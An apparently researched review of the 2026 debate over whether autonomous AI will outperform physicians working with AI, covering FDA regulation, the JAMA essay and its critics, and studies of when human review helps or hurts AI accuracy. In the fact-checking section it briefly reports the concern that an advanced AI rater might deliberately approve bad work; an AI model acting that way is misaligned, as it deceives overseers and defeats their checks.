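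The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 about devices that use generative AI. It suggests judging their risk by how autonomously they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause, and gives prescribing as an example of a fully autonomous action (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). Because testing every possible question to a chatbot is impractical, the agency is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first have to pass tests of its knowledge, safety and communication. Its manufacturer would then have to show that it works under realistic clinical conditions, possibly by testing it on old patient records, running it in the background or conducting a randomised trial (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

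The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would get useful systems to patients sooner, but once systems are in use, errors are hardest to notice in autonomous ones. The paper sets no rules, and the agency is taking comments until 19 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Others have proposed licensing such systems as practitioners.

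## The 2026 argument for care by AI alone, and the replies

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla predicted in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI working alone will soon provide better care than physicians, including those who use AI. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, is partly a reply to Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. In his book *A Giant Leap*, Wachter expects the best care to come from physicians aided by AI, and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class".

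### The argument

The essay has three premises:

1. Generative AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, it is also better than a human-AI team.
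3. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly and physicians who rely on it may lose their skills.

The authors conclude that AI alone will probably be ready for real patients in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that physicians equalled or beat the AI in a few studies since 2024. They also note that language models still behave unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to make them fail, and that robots can't perform surgery or deliver babies unaided. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they think radiology is an exception that works best as a collaboration, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. That is consistent with their second premise, but pairing doctors with an AI that is no better than they are doesn't guarantee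 a good team. The radiologists who saw AI predictions for chest X-rays did not improve on average.

Two of the *JAMA* essay's authors have a financial interest in the subject. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, an online primary care company that his son Neal runs. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacks the journal for publishing them. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would welcome rebuttals by authors without conflicts if the journal applied that rule to everyone. In a follow-up essay, Khosla discloses that doctors supervise the AI at his son's company, so the company currently sells the kind of care the *JAMA* essay ranks second. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the essay relies on, but they don't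 make its argument wrong.

### Whether AI is better at the five tasks

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compare AI with physicians. The table shows five of them.

| Test | Physicians (%) | AI alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Correct first diagnosis, 159 text consultations with actors | 66 | 78 |
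| Correct diagnosis among three suggestions, consultations with images | 68 | 80 |
| Appropriate plan at the first visit, 100 scenarios with actors | 72 | 95 |
| Correct diagnosis, 311 emergency department records | 78.1 | 87.8 |

The AI did best in every test, but none of the tests reproduced an ordinary appointment. In the three tests with actors, physicians had to type their questions into a chat window, a format that suits a chatbot but that physicians don't normally use. The emergency cases came from real records, but software generated the patients' side of the conversation from their discharge summaries.

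Given 56 difficult cases and a budget of $8,000, Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at a 19.1% lower cost per case, Medical Economics reports. But the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access. Banning internet searches makes sense when cases come from a journal, because a search could turn up the answer. But a doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up and call a specialist, so the result compares MAI-DxO with a physician's memory and reasoning rather than with ordinary practice. The AI's lead was much smaller in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, where physicians could use their normal references.

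The authors set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies tested older versions of ChatGPT. As epocrates points out, the models the essay relies on, GPT-4, o1-preview and o3, are out of date too. Age is a weaker objection to the essay's evidence, because a newer model would probably also beat physicians if an old one did, but might still beat them if an old one lost. This defends only the first premise, though, and doesn't show that physicians would treat a newer model's advice as they treated GPT-4's.

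Averages can also hide dangerous mistakes. Researchers tested 31 language models on NOHARM, a benchmark built from 100 real requests by primary care doctors for specialist advice. In 22.2% of cases, the worst model made recommendations that could cause severe harm. Models that did well on medical knowledge tests were only moderately more likely to be safe.

### Getting the facts from real patients

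Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform physicians when someone has already assembled the facts. He doubts that it can get those facts from patients, who often don't know which details matter. He cites the Oxford study in which people with chatbots did worse than people with search engines.

Wachter (2026) published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply to him in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They call the Oxford study "just a bad study" because its participants were passing on someone else's symptoms from a written scenario. They argue that a person with the worst headache of their life would tell the chatbot so. This could explain why the chatbots often failed to mention a relevant condition, but not why users left out so many of the relevant conditions the chatbots did mention.

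They also cite Google's AMIE, the chatbot in the second row of the table. Physicians who assessed the consultations rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for the doctors. For family history, the figures were 50% and 21%. However, the patients were actors who had learned a consistent story.

Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits to a virtual urgent care clinic. An AI interviewed each patient by text and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made the final decision. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians'. The study thus compares AI alone with a team, using facts that the AI collected itself.

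But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and that the AI gave no recommendation in about a fifth of cases. The study therefore supports delegating some cases to the AI more than it supports replacing the physician. Some of the physicians may also not have read the recommendations they had access to, in which case they were working without AI in practice.

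A randomised trial with real patients also tested the fifth task. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. They may have been faster mainly because the AI was available every day, which is a real benefit but not evidence of better judgement.

### Whether a physician makes the AI worse

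The second premise is based mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which human-AI teams performed worse on average than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human alone. The first study in the table above fits this pattern. Physicians who used the AI listed the correct diagnosis in 51.7% of cases, 7.3 percentage points more than physicians who did not use it and 7.4 points less than the AI alone.

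An average across experiments doesn't establish a rule, though, and many individual teams beat a stronger AI. Emanuel argues more generally, in his interview with Southwick, that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, physicians who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to remove them. The override formula supports him. Out of 10,000 answers, such an AI would get ten wrong. Even a reviewer who corrected all ten would do net harm if she changed more than ten of the 9,990 right answers, or about one in 1,000, to wrong ones.

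None of the systems in the table is close to 99.9% accuracy. The AI in the emergency department study was right 87.8% of the time, which leaves 1,220 errors in 10,000 answers. A reviewer who corrected half of those errors could change up to 6.9% of the right answers to wrong ones without lowering overall accuracy. At the override rates estimated from the trial in which researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, review would leave the accuracy of such an AI almost unchanged. The second premise therefore becomes more plausible as AI improves, and it is weakest for the systems that provide most of the evidence for the first premise.

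A commenter on Prasad's post raises another problem with applying the trials to clinics. An expert has already checked every fact in a vignette, so a physician has no false information to correct. Real records contain mistakes that staff copy from one note to the next. The commenter describes a live record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening, and cites a 2025 experiment in which language models repeated or elaborated on a planted false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. A physician who notices such a mistake has information the AI lacks, but the commenter gives no figures for how often physicians notice.

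### Losing skills

The main evidence for the claim that AI erodes physicians' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible growths on the video while a doctor moves the camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

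The result is worrying, but the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The endoscopists may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Even if the loss is real, it doesn't clearly help the case for AI alone. The study shows that H, the score of people working without AI, may fall. That supports the argument only if teams also fall further behind the AI, which depends on which of its answers doctors override. Doctors with weaker skills would probably correct fewer of the AI's errors, but they might also trust it more and override fewer of its right answers. Handing tasks over completely would presumably leave doctors with even less practice. Emanuel himself told Southwick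 that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks.

### Better processes and the Kenyan trial

Most of the studies behind the essay measure how well someone performs a step in care, such as naming a diagnosis or following a guideline. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that decades of work on healthcare quality show that improving such steps does not always improve patients' health. Some steps are strongly linked to good outcomes, but hospitals adopted others on weak evidence. He wants any trials of AI-only care to measure clinical outcomes, safety and patients' experience.

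His example is a randomised trial at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without help from a language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care because physicians are scarce. The system, AI Consult, read the notes as an officer typed them and automatically offered advice, which the officer could ignore. It cost about four cents per patient.

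Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with AI had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (0.55 to 1.08).

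Ranji's claim that AI did not affect this outcome is stronger than the result allows. The interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. With a baseline of only about 20 failures per 1,000, even perfect care could not have made a large difference, and the trial had too few failures to detect a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial of AI-only care would face the same obstacle.

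The trial also cannot refute the essay, because it compared officers using AI with officers working alone and had no AI-alone arm. Emanuel and his co-authors predict that teams will fail to use some of the AI's good advice, and the trial contains some evidence that its teams did fail in this way. The experts examined 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had issued its most serious warning. They rated 91.8% of its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6%.

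Officers may have had reasons that the records did not show, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Nobody knows whether following the advice would have prevented treatment failures, so Ranji's main point, that better plans on paper are not yet evidence of healthier patients, still holds. In The Blaze's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026), a practising internist similarly objects that none of the studies Emanuel cites is a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial with hard clinical end points. The demand for hard end points is fair, but it is difficult to see how a trial of diagnosis could use a placebo.

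### What physicians do besides deciding

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" and insists that physicians stay in the loop. In the same week as the essay, it released a framework with the Digital Medicine Society that gives physicians lasting responsibility for human connection, clinical judgement and the proper use of technology. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asks in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. He also disputes that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine.

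Neither remark addresses whether AI is more accurate, and the AMA, which represents physicians, also has an interest in the answer. Whyte's more direct objections, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, are that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some don't support the authors' claim. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that he is predicting the next four years. This is reasonable for a forecast, but it implies that the case for replacing physicians today is incomplete. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol calls the claim unproven for the same reason.

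A better argument in the AMA's framework is that physicians have to weigh competing risks in light of each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Two patients with the same disease may reasonably want different treatments, so researchers couldn't use an answer key to judge which decision was right. A chatbot can also ask about preferences, but most of the studies in the essay didn't test whether it does this well.

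Wachter grants that doctors "may sometimes get in the way" of an accurate AI, but thinks the essay neglects what they offer beyond diagnosis and treatment, such as delivering a grim prognosis or guiding someone to the right choice. He compares physicians to doormen. People expected automatic doors to make doormen redundant, but luxury buildings still employ them because they also take in parcels and listen to residents' complaints.

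Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doormen doesn't kill anyone. They cite estimates that American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and that 15% to 35% of older people living at home receive drugs unsuitable for their age. These figures show that physicians make many mistakes, but not how many they would make if they worked with a good AI, as Wachter recommends.

The two sides could both be right if comforting and explaining don't require the power to overrule the AI. Prasad suggests this when he asks how much of an oncologist's week is spent on conversations about the end of life, and whether a nurse with a good bedside manner could have them instead. But some of these conversations change the decision. A patient who learns what chemotherapy involves may decide against it, and whoever is in the room then has to change the plan.

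Wachter also sees a problem with the arrangement he prefers. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he repeats legal scholar Michelle Mello's question about whether it is fair to make a physician responsible for catching an AI's error after the AI has been right 20 times in a row. The physician would face the lawsuit. If review is unreliable, requiring a doctor to check the AI's work may do more to assign blame than to protect patients.

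### Licensing AI to practise

Despite their disagreement, Wachter and Emanuel had already argued with Bergman, in *JAMA* in May 2026, that AI that works without a physician should have to be licensed. Their proposal covers AI that diagnoses patients, recommends treatment and decides how urgently someone needs care "without clinician review of each case", as quoted in *Six Reasons We Are Not Ready for Autonomous AI Doctors*. The critic who wrote that post prefers the view in another paper from the same week, that AI should be a tool that gives clinicians their work back.

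Wachter can support licensing and still think AI-only care is second best, because patients who receive it need protection whether or not something better exists. The licensed AI would have a much wider scope than the autonomous systems now in use, so a licensing body would share the FDA's problem of how to test an AI to which patients might bring almost any complaint.

Exams like those for doctors would be a poor guide on their own, as the Oxford study showed. Supervised practice would be more informative, particularly if physicians recorded their own decision before seeing the AI's and someone followed the patients afterwards. Regulators could then compare the physician's decision, the AI's decision and the reviewed decision for the same patients, a comparison that the Kenyan trial and most of the studies in the *JAMA* essay did not allow.

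## Why people lower the accuracy of a stronger AI, and when they raise it

As an AI improves, a person reviewing its answers has fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The same reviewer can therefore raise accuracy with one version of a system and lower it with the next. The teams that beat a stronger AI usually included people who made different mistakes from the AI, and they often had a rule for deciding whose answer to use.

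### The break-even condition

In the override formula, a reviewer breaks even when the errors she corrects, (1 − *a*)*c*, equal the right answers she spoils, *a*·*s*. This means that:

*s*/*c* = (1 − *a*)/*a*

The right-hand side is the ratio of the AI's wrong answers to its right ones, and it shrinks quickly as the AI improves. The table applies the condition to a reviewer who catches 40% of the AI's errors. The last column shows how she changes the accuracy if she also makes 5% of the AI's right answers wrong.

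| AI accuracy (%) | Right answers she can spoil before doing harm (%) | Effect if she spoils 5% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | +4.0 |
| 95 | 2.1 | −2.8 |
| 99 | 0.4 | −4.6 |

Her skill is the same in every row. She goes from useful to harmful when the AI's accuracy passes about 89%.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes an experiment in which human input helped when the AI was made less accurate. Researchers degraded the AI's advice from about 80% accuracy to about 60%. Policies that had learned when to use human input then did better than the AI alone, and they used it less as its cost rose.

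If reviewers trusted a better AI more and made half as many overrides of each kind, *s*/*c* would stay the same, so they would still do harm, but less of it. Trust can also make people miss errors they would otherwise have caught. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews two examples. Recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions.

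The break-even condition treats all errors as equally bad. If each error the reviewer corrects is *k* times as costly as each one she introduces, the limit becomes:

*s*/*c* = *k*(1 − *a*)/*a*

With a 99% accurate AI, the reviewer in the table would be worth having if the errors she caught were more than about 12 times as harmful as the ones she made. In the German screening study, overruling a "normal" label produced 94 false alarms for every cancer found, so it did more good than harm only if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

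Average accuracy also doesn't always show who benefits. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a human-AI team can outperform both the human and the AI across a whole dataset while doing worse for some groups of people. Conversely, a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may still help a group for whom the AI works badly.

### What people do with advice they disagree with

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to estimate *c* and *s* across many tasks. It reanalysed ten datasets of more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time.

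In about 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person was initially wrong, but people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of these. In about 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person was initially right, and people kept their answer in 80% of these. Assuming nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with, people corrected about 45% of the AI's errors and spoiled about 18% of its right answers. That makes *s*/*c* about 0.40, above the break-even ratio of 0.30, so their review lowered accuracy by roughly 3.5 points compared with the AI alone.

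People were therefore quite good at rejecting bad advice. They did worse than the AI because they also rejected most of the good advice they disagreed with, which was more common than the bad advice. These results are averages across very different tasks, and people with advice did better than the AI on some of those tasks.

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person's independent answer decides if they disagree. Nobody has to judge the AI's advice. In simulations using the existing answers, the procedure beat giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). The procedure also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer. Expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with advice alone.

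The procedure seems to have prevented the loss without raising accuracy much above the AI's own. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong. By the same calculation as before, *c* is about 0.27 and *s* about 0.08, so their ratio is almost exactly break-even. On average, the result would be about as accurate as the AI alone, but would require consulting a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

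### When people and the AI fail on the same cases

Another opinion may add little because people evidently struggled with many of the cases that the AI got wrong. The second person was right only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, compared with 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong.

Researchers measure this overlap by the correlation between two judges' errors. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person in 70. If their errors are independent, the person is right in seven of the AI's ten failures. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the person is right in only about three, even though their accuracy is still 70%. With that correlation, the AI is right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements, so the person would need a very good reason to overrule it.

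Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to turn this idea into a formal limit in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* In their model of yes-or-no decisions, the person and the AI each get a noisy signal about the right answer, with normally distributed noise of the same size. Each gives an answer and a confidence level, and a rule combines the two responses. The model excludes discussion that might lead to a new answer.

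Guo and colleagues claim that a rule can beat the better partner if and only if the correlation between the partners' errors is below a threshold, *ρ**. For two equally accurate partners who do little better than chance, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy, *a*.

The threshold is unreliable outside that special case. For equal partners, Guo and colleagues' formula reduces to *a*²/(1 − *a*), which gives 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 3.2 at 80%. A threshold of 3.2 would rule out nothing, because a correlation can't exceed 1, yet they use 0.8 at 80% accuracy. They also write that nearly perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, although both versions of the threshold rise with accuracy. They leave the full proofs to an extended version of the paper.

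"Impossible" also seems too strong. If the two signals are jointly normal and equally reliable, averaging them always improves accuracy unless they are perfectly correlated. For two radiologists who are each 75% accurate, averaging would add a little over 2 percentage points if their errors had a correlation of 0.4, and well under half a point if the correlation were 0.8. Guo and colleagues' data fit the weaker conclusion that high correlation makes the gain small. In 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, combining answers raised accuracy by 4.2% on average when the correlation was below their threshold and by 0.3% (95% confidence interval −0.2% to 0.8%) when it was above.

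This model assumes that a rule combines the answers well. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, instead model a person who sees the AI's advice and counts shared evidence twice, as the chest X-ray radiologists seem to have done. The benefit of advice is then the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. The best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

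- With little overlap, the team beats both partners at first, but the AI alone wins once it is good enough.
- With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person worse. A better AI produces synergy, and a better one still does best alone.
- With high overlap, advice never helps enough to be worthwhile, so the best choice goes straight from the person alone to the AI alone.

The AI alone eventually outperforms the team in all three cases, but only because the model assumes that the AI keeps improving while people keep using it just as badly. The model also assumes that the overlap stays about the same as the AI improves, because the AI draws on a fixed pool of sources. If people learned to use the AI's advice better, the team could stay ahead for longer.

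Finding out which case applies requires data on both partners. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Peng and others that, without data on how two partners' predictions vary together, one generally can't guarantee that combining them will beat each partner's own calibrated predictions. A hospital that knows only the average accuracy of its doctors and its AI therefore can't know whether combining them will help.

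### Pooling physicians' and models' diagnoses

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, achieved synergy by using a formula to combine the opinions of physicians and language models. They used 2,133 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians work through cases, and 40,762 responses from physicians. They also asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to each give their five most likely diagnoses for each vignette.

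Their software pooled the answers in four steps:

1. It converted every diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that two names for one disease counted as the same answer.
2. It gave each diagnosis a score of 1 divided by its rank, so a third choice scored one-third.
3. It multiplied that score by a weight based on how accurate the source had been on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared one.
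4. It added up the scores and ranked the diagnoses by their totals.

Four of the five models did better than the average physician, but adding one physician's answers still improved the results of every model and of all five combined.

Physicians did worse on the cases that models missed, but they still got many of them right. Individual physicians listed the right diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, and in 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom had the same first choice; two models more often did. Right answers therefore accumulated points, while wrong ones were spread across many diseases. This advantage is smaller in yes-or-no tasks, where two wrong answers are always the same.

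Physicians probably lowered the AI's score in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, but they raised it in Zöller's study. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. One possible explanation is that physicians in Zöller's study could not reject a model's correct diagnosis and could only add points to a rival one.

The gain may be smaller with newer models, since it was smallest for the best of the five models tested, all of which date from 2023 or early 2024. Zöller and colleagues think the gain they measured is probably an upper limit on the benefit in a clinic, because the platform's editors may choose cases for their educational value and leave out very common ones. They did not test what happens when a physician sees the pooled list and can override it in making the final decision.

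### Feedback and explanations

People can learn which of an AI's answers to doubt if they find out afterwards which answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to check how often experiments gave participants that chance. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included conditions that showed participants the right answers.

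The table gives the estimated difference between the team and its better partner, in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals.

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback made little difference when the AI gave no explanation. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the outcome. This could be why the original meta-analysis found no overall benefit from explanations, since most experiments that provided them gave no feedback.

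The evidence is thin. Only 24 effect sizes come from experiments with both feedback and explanations, and the interval for their average includes zero. None of the papers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the experiments that provided it may have had easier tasks or more suitable AI systems. But the direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for each of the meta-analysis's other factors, one at a time.

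Learning may also raise a team's accuracy to the AI's level but no higher. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to follow a better AI when they had useful clues about its reliability.

Outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late or never, as when a radiologist misses a cancer or a judge jails a defendant. Overall scores are no substitute. The radiologists reading prostate scans still did not match the AI after learning them, perhaps because an average doesn't show which predictions to reject.

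### Checking facts with human and AI raters

A system can also use the AI's own confidence to decide when a person should answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, a task that matters for supervising AI. The test used 1,918 sentences that high-quality raters had already labelled.

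The AI rater made 50 attempts at judging each sentence, searching the web and selecting quotations each time. The researchers took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid attempts that agreed with it as its confidence. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

The AI was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, getting 60.5% right compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is modest because only about one sentence in seven went to people. It may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

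They then tested nine kinds of AI assistance for the people checking the difficult sentences. Showing the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict helped most, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict, which these raters didn't see, was right, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, not significantly different from the unaided raters' 61.5%.

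Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to as much as 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments avoided this harm but didn't improve accuracy. These results suggest that an explanation can lower accuracy when it argues for a conclusion, while raw evidence leaves people freer to reach their own.

With evidence, the human majority got 84.5% of the difficult sentences right, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, more experienced raters reached 90.3% overall without assistance. Evidence did not improve their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

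*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem with showing people an uncertain model's answers. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it got right, but by only 5.3 points, not a significant gain, on those it got wrong. Delegation sends people these questions because the model is likely to get them wrong, so showing people its answers can undermine the independent judgement that makes delegation useful.

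Jain and colleagues also give reasons for keeping people involved that don't depend on average accuracy. An advanced AI rater might deliberately approve bad work, and people have to be consulted about what they value. A test on ordinary factual sentences doesn't measure either benefit. Such tests will also become harder to run if AI surpasses the experts who supply the correct answers, because researchers would then struggle to tell whether a person who overrode the AI had corrected it or introduced an error.

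### Comparing the cases

The table sorts the main cases by whether people had private information, whether they learned the outcomes, how much their errors overlapped with the AI's, and how they divided the work.

| Case | Private information | Feedback | Error overlap | Division of labour | Team compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with GPT-4, diagnosis trial | None | None | Not measured | None | Probably lower |
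| Public with chatbots | The scenario, until they typed it in | None | Not measured | None | Lower |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | Clinical history in half of the conditions | None reported | Substantial | None | Probably lower for most |
| Mammograms, AI plus one radiologist | Unclear | Often months or years later | Partial | Separate readings | More cancers found, more recalls |
| Bail judges | Details the algorithm did not use | Only for released defendants | Not measured | None | Lower for about 90% |
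| Hiring managers | Impressions of applicants | Only for people hired | Not measured | None | Unknown, but more overrides meant shorter stays |
| Freestyle chess, 2005 | None | After each game | Partial | People chose between engines | Higher |
| Recent correspondence chess | None | After each game | Not measured | None fixed | Unknown, but nearly all games drawn |
| Pooled diagnoses | None | After each case | Partial | Separate answers, combined by formula | Higher |
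| Fact-checking | Results of their own searches | None reported | Partial | By the AI's confidence | Higher |

The team did better in four cases, if the mammograms are judged by the number of cancers found. In these cases, people chose between several chess engines, read the images separately, contributed to a weighted vote, or took over where the AI was unsure. None of these roles was to accept or reject a single AI's finished answer, which fits the mechanism. But some of the AI systems, such as the chess engines of 2005, were also much weaker than current ones.

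The bail judges and the chatbot users both had some information the AI lacked, but they mostly did worse than the AI, so that alone was not enough to raise accuracy.

Error overlap is the least studied of the four factors, although researchers could often estimate it from data they already have. If unaided people and the AI answered the same cases, researchers can count how often the people were right where the AI was wrong. Six vignettes are too few for this estimate, but a hospital could make it with a few hundred of its own cases before deciding whether its doctors should review the AI's answers, take over some of the cases, or vote alongside it.
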